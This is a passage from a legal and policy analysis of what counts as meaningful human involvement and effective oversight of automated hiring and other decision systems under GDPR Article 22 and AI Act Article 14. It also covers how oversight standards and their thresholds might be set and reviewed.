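Two of the paper's examples show how a person can have formal power without influence. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment service sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally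 responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Management set targets for the number of notices, which gave staff a reason to skip proper reviews, and many did.

National guidance is becoming more specific about what makes human involvement meaningful in practice. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, which it divided into people, technology and design, process, and governance. The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, wrote the test into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation which cases qualify.

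### Would the pending amendments change the test?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, separately from the AI amendment that the legislators adopted in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

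Member states seem to have resisted the change in structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the change's apparent removal from an early compromise text. In the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, a marked-up draft from June 2026 appears to phrase Article 22 as a right again, but its recital keeps the looser reading of "necessary". The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, so the wording may have changed since June. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

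The Commission's text and the June draft both appear to keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the rulings on what counts as human involvement would remain relevant, though less often. At present, a data protection authority could tell the chain that automated rejection isn't necessary because 44 recruiters could read the 7,000 applications. That argument would fail under the looser test, and the chain would have less reason to involve a recruiter in each decision. More applicants would then depend on asking for human intervention after the program had rejected them.

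### Deciding and monitoring

The rulings on Article 22 concern people who supposedly make decisions, while Article 14 describes someone who watches a system and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these roles differ in kind and that the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure the difference. Their proposed causal test is whether the process would still produce an output if the person did nothing.

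The hiring program could work in two ways. In one version, a rejection goes out only if a recruiter approves it, which makes the recruiter a "gate". In the other, a rejection goes out after two days unless a recruiter stops it, which makes the recruiter a "switch". If the recruiter fell ill for three weeks and nobody took over, the first version would reject nobody and the second would reject everyone the program ranked too low. A widely used scale of automation places approval and veto on neighbouring levels, as if a veto involved only a little more automation.

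Baum and Laux treat an overseer under Article 14 as a switch with further qualifications. The person must be systematically prepared for the role and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks, though they concede that nobody has settled how much reduction is "substantial". Article 22, by contrast, is most naturally read as requiring a gate, meaning a formal approval step. Baum and Laux conclude that good monitoring can protect people better than such a step, even though only the step seems to satisfy Article 22's wording.

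Their contrast depends on the wording, which is no longer the whole test. Regulators and the Amsterdam judges have also looked at whether the person had competence and real influence, which brings Article 22 closer to Article 14 than its text suggests. The AI Act doesn't fit the scheme perfectly either, because its rule that two people must confirm a biometric match creates two gates but appears in the article on human oversight.

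Baum and Laux allow for one person having both roles but regard this as a design problem. A recruiter who approves every rejection may have trouble judging the process from a distance because they are part of it. Baum and Laux suggest either having a separate person review overall patterns or having the system show where the recruiter's judgements differ from an independent benchmark. They don't claim to interpret the Act's terms, so their scheme is better suited to designing an oversight arrangement than to predicting how a court would rule on it.

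### The clerk and the supervisor

Suppose a clerk at the chain has to approve every rejection and approves them all without opening a file. The clerk is a gate, but under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement doesn't count if the person has no actual influence on the result. The rejections are therefore still solely automated, and the chain needs an exception. The arrangement also fails under Article 14, because a clerk who never stops a rejection doesn't reduce risk.

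The clerk is hard to identify from the outside. If the program is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a batch of 200 has a 13 per cent chance of containing no mistake. A flawless recruiter who read every file in such a batch would approve them all, leaving the same list of approvals as the clerk. The SCHUFA test, which asks whether the decision draws strongly on the score, makes this worse. A recruiter who agrees with the program 99 per cent of the time because it is right 99 per cent of the time may appear to meet that test. The Court did not have to distinguish between a bank that follows a score blindly and one that checks it and agrees. A more accurate program could therefore make it harder for the chain to show that a person decides.

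Suppose a supervisor never handles single cases but reads a weekly report on rejection rates by diploma, sex and age, and can suspend the program or have its settings changed. The supervisor might discover that the program marks down foreign diplomas, a pattern that no single file would reveal. This could be effective oversight under Article 14, at least in combination with other measures. But nobody has considered any individual applicant, so every rejection is solely automated.

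Holding all rejections until the Friday review would improve the arrangement. Baum and Laux would then class it with real-time monitoring, because the supervisor could act before a decision takes effect. The change would probably make no difference under Article 22, since the supervisor would still look only at totals.

Alert-triggered intervention, one of the three types of measure in the draft oversight standard, has the same weakness. On the chain's busy day, recruiters check about 400 of the 7,000 applications. Even if they handle each alert perfectly, the program alone makes every rejection among the other 6,600.

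| Arrangement at the chain | Solely automated under Article 22? | Effective under Article 14? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every rejection unread | Probably | No |
| A supervisor reviews weekly totals | Yes | Possibly |
| Recruiters check only the alerts | Yes, for rejections without an alert | Possibly |
| A recruiter reads every file and decides, but badly | No | Probably not |

### No presumption for data protection

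The software company could therefore follow every clause of a cited oversight standard while its customer breached Article 22 of the GDPR. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act requirements listed in the standard's annex. The legislators left the GDPR intact and stated in the recitals that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under data protection law. Article 14 of the AI Act also applies to the provider, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR normally applies to the deployer.

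A data protection authority investigating the chain might regard a certificate for the hiring program as a sign of care, but it does not have to accept the certificate as proof. The GDPR has its own codes of conduct and certification schemes, and even a certificate under those does not reduce the controller's responsibility. Conversely, if the chain has a recruiter read and decide every application, it may avoid Article 22 altogether, but the software company must still build a system that people can oversee effectively.

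If the software company's brochure advertises "certified human oversight", the chain may wrongly assume that its rejections are no longer automated decisions. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring the instructions for use to state which outputs take effect without a person considering the individual case. The software company knows this from its design, and the chain needs the information for its impact assessment.

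### What a standard could borrow

Authority is the easiest element to adopt from the case law, and the AI Act already requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have it. A provider can make a recruiter's decision final in the software, so that an "invite" doesn't need a manager's approval, and can log any later reversal. The log would not prevent a manager from banning overrides, as happened in Poland, but an inspector could use it to see when managers had reversed a recruiter's override.

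To give the recruiter access to all the facts, the screen should let them open the complete application, including pages the program didn't read, and record information from outside the system, such as notes from a phone call with the applicant. An assessor can check both in a few minutes. The Uber ruling suggests that the affected person should also have a way to respond before the decision takes effect. The software company could build this into the two-day hold on rejections. A rule on which facts are relevant would be harder to write, because relevance depends on the job and the applicant.

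The 2018 guidelines do not list time among their conditions, but the EDPS wants organisations to provide enough of it. It explains that no single figure would work, because checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the person is committing an offence. A standard could instead require the provider to measure how long competent users need for each type of case and to put the result in the instructions. If the trials showed three minutes per application, an applicant's lawyer could use that documented figure under either law against a chain that allowed its recruiters twelve seconds.

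Records would also help. Uber lost partly because it could not show who its employees were and what they knew. The software can store which documents a recruiter opened and whether they had completed the training. These records are personal data about the recruiter, so the chain would need rules on who may see them.

Influence, as courts understand it, is much harder to turn into a clause. The provider can measure how often recruiters in a trial correct the program, but influence in a disputed case depends on why a particular recruiter agreed with a particular score. A recruiter may open the file, spend three minutes on it and still accept the score only because a machine produced it. The EDPS would regard that as automation, even though the log would look like evidence of a careful review. "Draws strongly" is similarly difficult because it describes how the chain uses the scores after the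 sale. A standard that set a limit, such as following the program in at most 95 per cent of cases, would have the same drawback as a minimum override rate, and a court could still find that a chain below the limit relied too heavily on the score.

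## Which decisions are engineering and which are value judgments

A standard might limit recruiters to following an AI system's recommendations in at most 95 per cent of cases. Experiments could show what happens at 95 per cent and at 90, but not which limit is right. Somebody has to choose between the results, and that is a value judgment. Most decisions in an oversight standard combine measurement with a choice of this kind, and the drafters are better qualified to measure than to choose.

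### What measurement settles, decision by decision

Whether an overseer helps at all depends on how much worse a missed error is than a wrong override. Researchers can measure the consequences of both, such as how many weeks a wrongly rejected baker stays out of work and how much an unnecessary interview costs the chain. But deciding how many unnecessary interviews are acceptable to prevent one lost job is a value judgment, on which the baker and the chain would probably disagree.

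Measurement can still make it unnecessary to settle exactly how much worse one error is than the other. If one screen leads to a higher detection rate and a lower false-override rate than another, it is better however harmful each error is. If it does better on one rate and worse on the other, test results show the ratio of harms at which the better choice changes. In the earlier example, a strong warning cut missed bad rankings from 22 to 11 a day but raised wrong overrides from 17 to 35. The warning is worth having if a missed bad ranking does more than about 1.6 times the harm of a wrong override. Someone who thinks it does three times the harm and someone who thinks it does ten times can therefore agree on the warning.

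Different harms are easier to compare in medicine than in recruitment, which has no common scale for them. Health economists convert harms into years of healthy life, so a hospital can compare an insulin overdose with a delayed dose. This conversion still involves value judgments, such as whether a year counts the same at 30 and at 80, but health services have had decades to argue about them.

The minimum detection rate depends partly on how a missed bad ranking is weighed against a good ranking wrongly overridden. If the two errors counted equally, recruiters who caught only 18 of the 56 bad rankings among the day's alerts would do slightly more good than harm, since they wrongly override about 17 good ones. They would still leave the other 38 bad rankings in place, and Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, so breaking even is hardly enough. Tests can show what rate is achievable.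 If recruiters using the best screen on the market catch 75 per cent of bad rankings, a minimum of 90 per cent would keep every product off the market, and a minimum of 40 per cent would admit careless designs. Choosing a figure in between means deciding how many wrongful rejections a better screen must prevent to justify its cost.

Experiments can show which qualifications fail to predict an overseer's skill. Years of experience did not predict skill among the American bail judges or the Australian passport officers. But experiments can't settle what the pass mark for a skills test should be, or whether some decisions should be reserved for a particular profession regardless of scores. If trained nurses caught wrong insulin doses as often as doctors did, a hospital might still want a doctor to confirm doses, because patients can hold doctors to stricter professional duties.

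This decision also has a legal limit. In February 2026 the European Commission described the checklist it will use to assess the AI standards. Under one criterion, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not an economic operator's "competence or resources". Read strictly, this would prevent the drafters from prescribing a recruiter's qualifications. The Commission can't be reading it that strictly everywhere, because it also requested a standard on quality management, which concerns how providers run their organisations. The drafters could also avoid the problem by turning the qualification into a property of the product, requiring the software company to show that people with a stated level of training catch a stated share of deliberately planted errors on its screen.

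Tolerable workload looks like the most technical of these decisions. Suppose the software company's trials gave these results for the chain's 400 daily alerts:

| Time per alert | Recruiter hours a day | Detection rate | Bad rankings caught, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 10 | 40% | 22 |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 60% | 34 |
| 6 minutes | 40 | 70% | 39 |

Increasing review time from 1.5 to 3 minutes takes slightly less than an hour of extra work for each additional bad ranking caught, and increasing it from 3 to 6 minutes takes about three and a half hours. The trials establish these figures, and if detection collapsed below some review time, they would also rule out workloads that required faster review. But whether an employer should spend three and a half hours of a recruiter's time to correct one wrongful rejection is a value judgment about what the employer owes its applicants.

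Residual risk has the same structure, but it also involves a choice about how to spread the risk. In the earlier example, the software company allowed its program to wrongly reject 1 per cent of qualified applicants. If one in ten of those applicants trained abroad, the program could wrongly reject 5.5 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the others and still meet the limit. The company could instead apply the 1 per cent limit to each group separately. Tests would reveal the gap if someone compared the groups' results, but they would not show which version of the limit to adopt.

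The hardest decision is whether a system may be used when no oversight arrangement passes. A test can show that all four designs the company tried failed, but not that a fifth would fail. The Act gives part of the answer, because Article 14 has no general exemption for systems that people cannot oversee effectively. But suppose the chain's recruiters wrongly reject 6 per cent of qualified applicants when they work without the program, and the program with its failed oversight arrangement wrongly rejects only 2 per cent. Keeping the program off the market would then mean that more qualified applicants are wrongly rejected.

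There is a serious argument for banning a hiring program even if it makes fewer mistakes on average than recruiters do. If recruiters at six companies judge an applicant separately, the applicant has six chances. If all six companies use the same program and it misjudges foreign diplomas, an applicant with one may have no chance. A trial cannot determine how much weight to give the average and how much to give the person who is rejected every time.

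### Fixing the method and leaving the values open

Standards writers could standardise only the measurement. They would prescribe how to seed errors, how many to use, which rates to report and with what margin of error, and each provider would set its own limits. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on safety, describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Two medical device standards have left such limits to manufacturers for years. The risk-management standard, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to have criteria for acceptable risk but does not supply the figures, and the usability standard sets no pass rate.

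The best argument for this position is that it asks standards committees to do only what they are good at. Engineers and psychologists can agree on how to run a fair test even if they disagree about what score is good enough. A common method would also make results comparable, so the chain could see that recruiters catch 70 per cent of seeded errors with one program and 50 per cent with another.

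AI models can give different answers to the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that a test is reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, and that laboratories should report the variation they observe. This definition suits human overseers even better than models. Two laboratories that test the same hiring program with different recruiters will never get identical answers, but their detection rates should fall within a stated range of each other. Bisconti and Galisai also want providers to publish which functions they have and have not tested. For oversight, such a statement could disclose that the trials tested whether recruiters catch misread dates, but not whether they catch undervalued diplomas.

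The weakness of specifying a test method is that the method itself contains value judgments. Whoever chooses which errors to seed decides which errors count, and differences in results for women or for people who trained abroad will go unnoticed unless someone decides to report those results separately.

The position is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". A clause that only told providers to set a minimum detection rate would let one of them choose 20 per cent. The standard could narrow that freedom without fixing a figure by requiring a comparison, for example that decisions made with the system and its overseer be no worse than those of the process they replace. Medical researchers often test a new treatment this way, checking that it is not worse than the existing one by more than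 a set margin.

This could work for an insulin pump. The hospital knows how patients do on the existing treatment, and manufacturers have experience with setting risk criteria. Outsiders also review the result, because AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. The hiring program lacks almost all of this. Few chains know how many good applicants their recruiters used to reject, and the old process may have been discriminatory, which would make it a poor benchmark. The software company also assesses its own conformity, so no outsider has to review its limits before the program goes on sale.

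### Leaving the thresholds to legislators and courts

Critics of the first approach would take questions about rights out of the standard altogether. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that a technical standard can certify product safety but not compliance with fundamental rights, because violations of rights depend too much on context and only a court can determine whether one has occurred. Their argument is partly historical. The EU regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and environmental protection among the things a technical specification may cover, but not ethics or fundamental rights. EU law has treated harmonised standards as technical documents outside political judgement, and the AI Act is the first law to use them and the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU rules, to protect rights.

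The hiring program marks down gaps in a CV, which an employer can justify only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An airline that needs pilots with recent flying practice may have a good case, but a supermarket hiring shelf stackers probably doesn't. The software company sells the same program to both, so no certificate it obtains before the sale could establish whether the rule is justified for a particular employer.

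The distinction also matters for democratic reasons. In 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical matters. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and Gornet and Maxwell warn that industry can steer such bodies towards its own preferences. Companies can in theory ignore a harmonised standard, but Gornet and Maxwell consider this difficult or impossible in practice, so a committee's choice would be nearly as binding as law.

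The Commission disputes part of this picture. It told the Ombudswoman that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. This weakens the claim that industry simply outvotes everyone else, but it does not show who wrote which clause, and the Commission has no official statistics.

In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023), a volunteer expert on the French AI standardisation committee, offers a stronger reply, arguing that AI standards should take account of fundamental rights. The Act classes some systems as high-risk mainly because they can infringe rights, so anyone who sets out how to reduce those risks is already dealing with rights. She doesn't see this as a retreat by legislators, and she expects standards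 to help engineers understand how their systems affect rights. Her position is closer to Gornet and Maxwell's than it seems, since they also want standards to encourage good practice, but they object to the step from good practice to a certificate of compliance.

Leaving the thresholds to judges also has practical drawbacks. Courts decide individual cases, often years later, but the software company has to choose an alert setting before it sells the first copy. Legislators could act sooner. They can set a number when they think the stakes justify it, as they did with the two-person rule for biometric matches, but they chose not to set one for hiring.

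This position matters less for the insulin pump, because a wrong dose is an ordinary safety risk. But if the pump's alarms detected 95 per cent of dangerous doses for men and 85 per cent for women, the difference would raise a question of equal treatment, even if the average passed a safety threshold. Safety and rights questions can therefore arise in the same product, rather than dividing neatly between medical devices and hiring tools.

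### Setting thresholds sector by sector

Bisconti and Galisai propose that a general ("horizontal") standard specify methods, process duties and the form of the evidence, while sector profiles supply the thresholds. They reason that tolerance for error depends on the field, and that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that supports medical diagnosis. The general standard therefore shouldn't contain sector figures, but it should include "hooks", places where a profile can insert its own targets.

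In the clinical example, the general standard defines families of tests, and the profile for triage software adds minimum rates for detecting illness and for correctly clearing healthy people. These minimums apply at stated levels of prevalence. A condition like this matters as much for overseers as for software, because the balance between errors caught and good outputs rejected changes with the share of wrong outputs. The example covers only the software, so an oversight profile would also need a minimum standard for the doctor and the software together, such as a cap on the share of wrong doses that reach the patient.

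The necessary institutions already exist for medical devices. Regulators, notified bodies (the independent assessors) and professional societies debate acceptable error rates using clinical evidence. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act also moves towards relying on sector institutions. It provides for unified standards for AI in regulated products and, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, leaves AI in machinery to the sector's safety rules.

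Recruitment has no such structure, and no EU product law covers hiring software. Bisconti and Galisai name healthcare, automated driving, rail, banking, critical infrastructure, education and public administration as fields for profiles, but not employment. Somebody would have to create a body to write a hiring profile. Trade unions and employers' associations are plausible candidates, since they already negotiate pay and working hours. They could agree, for instance, that a retailer must catch at least 60 per cent of bad rankings and spend at least three minutes on each alert. But unions represent people who have jobs and the associations represent employers, so neither represents rejected applicants.

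Layering has a drawback even where the institutions exist. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector's authority and the digital authority may each assume that the other is checking a particular control. This could easily happen with oversight. A medical regulator might treat the confirmation screen as an AI matter, while an AI regulator might treat the doctor's reaction to it as a clinical one.

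A sector threshold is still a value judgment. The proposal gives that judgment to people who know the field, which is an improvement if they have a mandate and if patients or applicants are represented among them. Otherwise, a hiring profile written by software vendors would be no more legitimate than a general standard written by the same vendors. Until a hiring profile exists, the general standard has to cover hiring tools without outside thresholds.

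### When the provider picks the figure

That leaves the choice to the software company. Process rules then seem only to pass the value judgment to the party with the strongest interest in a lenient answer, because better detection costs money and more alerts annoy customers.

The company often makes this choice without noticing. In the earlier comparison, the less sensitive alert setting saves the chain roughly 11 hours of work a day, but 14 more bad rankings never reach a recruiter. Recruiters catch 60 per cent of the bad rankings they see, so they would have corrected about eight of those 14. By choosing this setting, the company has decided that preventing one wrongful rejection is not worth about 80 minutes of a recruiter's time. The decision appears in the software as a number between 0 and 1, and perhaps nobody at the company would defend it if it were stated as this trade-off.

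Defenders of process rules reply that requiring a provider to write down its choice lets others challenge it. This is a good argument, though a limited one. An engineer who must record "we accept 14 additional unchecked errors a day in return for 11 hours" may well reconsider. A chain comparing two products can ask why one company accepts twice the risk, and an inspector can ask for the reasoning.

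But a choice can be challenged only if someone with a reason to object can see it. The documentation on the hiring program goes to authorities that request it, and the chain receives the instructions for use. The applicant, who bears the risk, sees neither. Laux, who co-wrote the analysis of automation bias in the AI Act, has argued with Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt that standards should require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the case can make the ethical decisions. Public reporting would make the reply convincing, because applicants could then see the choice.

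For the hiring program, a page in the instructions for use, which the software company also publishes, could state four things:

- the share of qualified applicants that the company allows its program to reject wrongly, overall and for each group it tested;
- how many wrong overrides it treats as equal to one missed error;
- the detection and false-override rates in its trials, with the time per case;
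- who chose these limits, and whom the company consulted.

A trade union, a journalist or an equality body could then object before anyone had to prove discrimination in an individual case. Companies would complain that competitors could read their risk limits, and some would describe the figures so vaguely that they revealed little. Detailed reporting rules would limit the vagueness but would not ensure that anyone reads the page, and a small vendor's hiring tool may never attract a journalist's or union's attention.

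The objection is weaker for an insulin pump. The manufacturer makes the first choice, but the notified body and the hospital that buys the pump have the knowledge and the incentive to question it.

### Oversight rules as cover for bad systems

A more radical criticism is that oversight rules can make matters worse. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). If they can't, Green argues, the rules give a flawed algorithm a legitimacy it would not otherwise have, and the agency that adopts it can avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it.

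The chain's 12-second reviews are an example. They put a recruiter's name under every rejection, so a program that wrongly rejects foreign diplomas looks like a supervised process, and its fault is harder to see than if no recruiter were involved. A cited standard could strengthen that impression, because the software company could advertise that its oversight conforms to European rules.

One reply to Green is that the AI Act requires oversight in addition to a good system, not as a substitute for one. Providers must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 directs oversight in particular at the risks that remain afterwards. This answers Green as far as the legal text goes, but a provider under pressure may still count on the overseer to make up for a weak model, as the software company did when it relied on a second recruiter to reduce its wrongful rejections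 from 3 per cent to 1.

The better reply is to test the assumption that Green says nobody examines. A provider that has to seed errors and publish the detection rate can no longer just assume that the recruiter will notice a bad ranking. Green proposes something similar for public agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, support the planned form of oversight with evidence, and submit both to public review before adoption. A standard could require the evidence but could not provide the public review. Unless failing the test had consequences, the evidence would become more paperwork, like the checklists.

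Wilson and colleagues make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They call its careless use "humanwashing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green their products are. The phrase comes from work on remote-controlled machines, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can join the circuit. A decision system usually has no such loop. For example, a system that rejects an applicant receives no information about what happens to them afterwards. The phrase therefore suggests a degree of control that may not exist, without specifying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening makes any difference.

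The paper also describes a legal incentive for vague claims about human oversight. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. A company could have benefited from claiming to have a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions create a similar incentive.

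The paper's evidence comes mainly from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination lost performance in decision tasks and when the AI alone was better than the person, but gained in tasks where people create something and when the person alone was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that improving a model may make the combination perform worse, which fits the calculation in which an overseer raised a good system's errors from 100 to 535.

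This is a serious problem for any standard that treats the presence of an overseer as a benefit in itself, but the review does not show that oversight is pointless. It compares average performance, whereas Article 14 is about preventing harm. A doctor who slightly lowers the average accuracy of dosing advice may still be worth having if they stop the one dose in a thousand that would kill. That claim needs its own evidence, which a provider can get by separately measuring how often the most dangerous errors are detected. This argument for oversight is weaker for the hiring program, because few of its individual errors are catastrophic. Its main danger is a pattern of unfair rejections, which a reviewer of weekly totals would be more likely to notice than a recruiter who approves single files.

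Wilson and colleagues also see prospects for combining people and machines if designers pay attention to who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. They want field studies of what people "in the loop" do. The draft oversight standard avoids one mistake they criticise, because its headings name particular activities, such as retrospective review and alert-triggered intervention, whereas the Spanish guide still sorts measures by whether the human is in, on or above the loop. Specific terms make empty claims easier to spot, but a company can still carry out an alert-triggered intervention badly.

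### Who can overrule the standards writers

The Commission reviews a finished standard before citing it. It plans to use AI Office staff, with support from the Joint Research Centre. In a rehearsal in February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and their structure and scope. The review can cover concepts as well as wording. The Commission has turned down an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because its concept of "risk" differed fundamentally from the Act's.

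The Commission considers itself responsible for legal certainty and for whether a standard's content matches the law, but says that it may not otherwise interfere in the technical content. A minimum detection rate of 60 per cent would be technical content, but it would also determine how much protection applicants get. If the Commission accepted the rate as a technical matter, no public body would have examined the value judgment in it.

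The review also comes only after the committee has made its compromises. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and described the Commission's review of the standards as meaningful. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the standards bodies.

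Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection that the standard does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and publishes the decision on its *Notification system* page. A restriction could be useful for oversight because the Commission could keep the standard but remove the presumption of conformity from, say, a clause on acceptable residual risk in hiring. A trade union or a group of rejected applicants cannot lodge an objection and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

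If the standards bodies do not produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write the requirements itself. Under Article 41 of the AI Act it may adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. One of the permitted grounds is that the harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, so the legislators foresaw that a committee might get these choices wrong. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power, though it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

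The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would clarify the role of common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would also require standards bodies to give civil society and smaller companies effective representation, and would provide free access to standards developed under EU law. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), points to an unresolved copyright problem that could matter if the Commission wanted to reuse text from an unfinished draft.

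Common specifications would make it clearer who is politically responsible for choosing thresholds, since the Commission answers to Parliament and member states take part in the procedure. They would not fully satisfy Gornet and Maxwell, because a detection rate set by the Commission would still be a general figure, and a judge would still have to decide whether a particular employer had discriminated.

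In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which allows it to interpret them. Ho-Dac adds that the EU courts can hear actions for annulment in connection with the formal objection procedure. Both routes are slow, and neither suits an applicant whom the chain has just turned down. That applicant can sue the chain for discrimination, and the judge does not have to accept the standard's 60 per cent, or anyone else's figure, as the measure of fairness.
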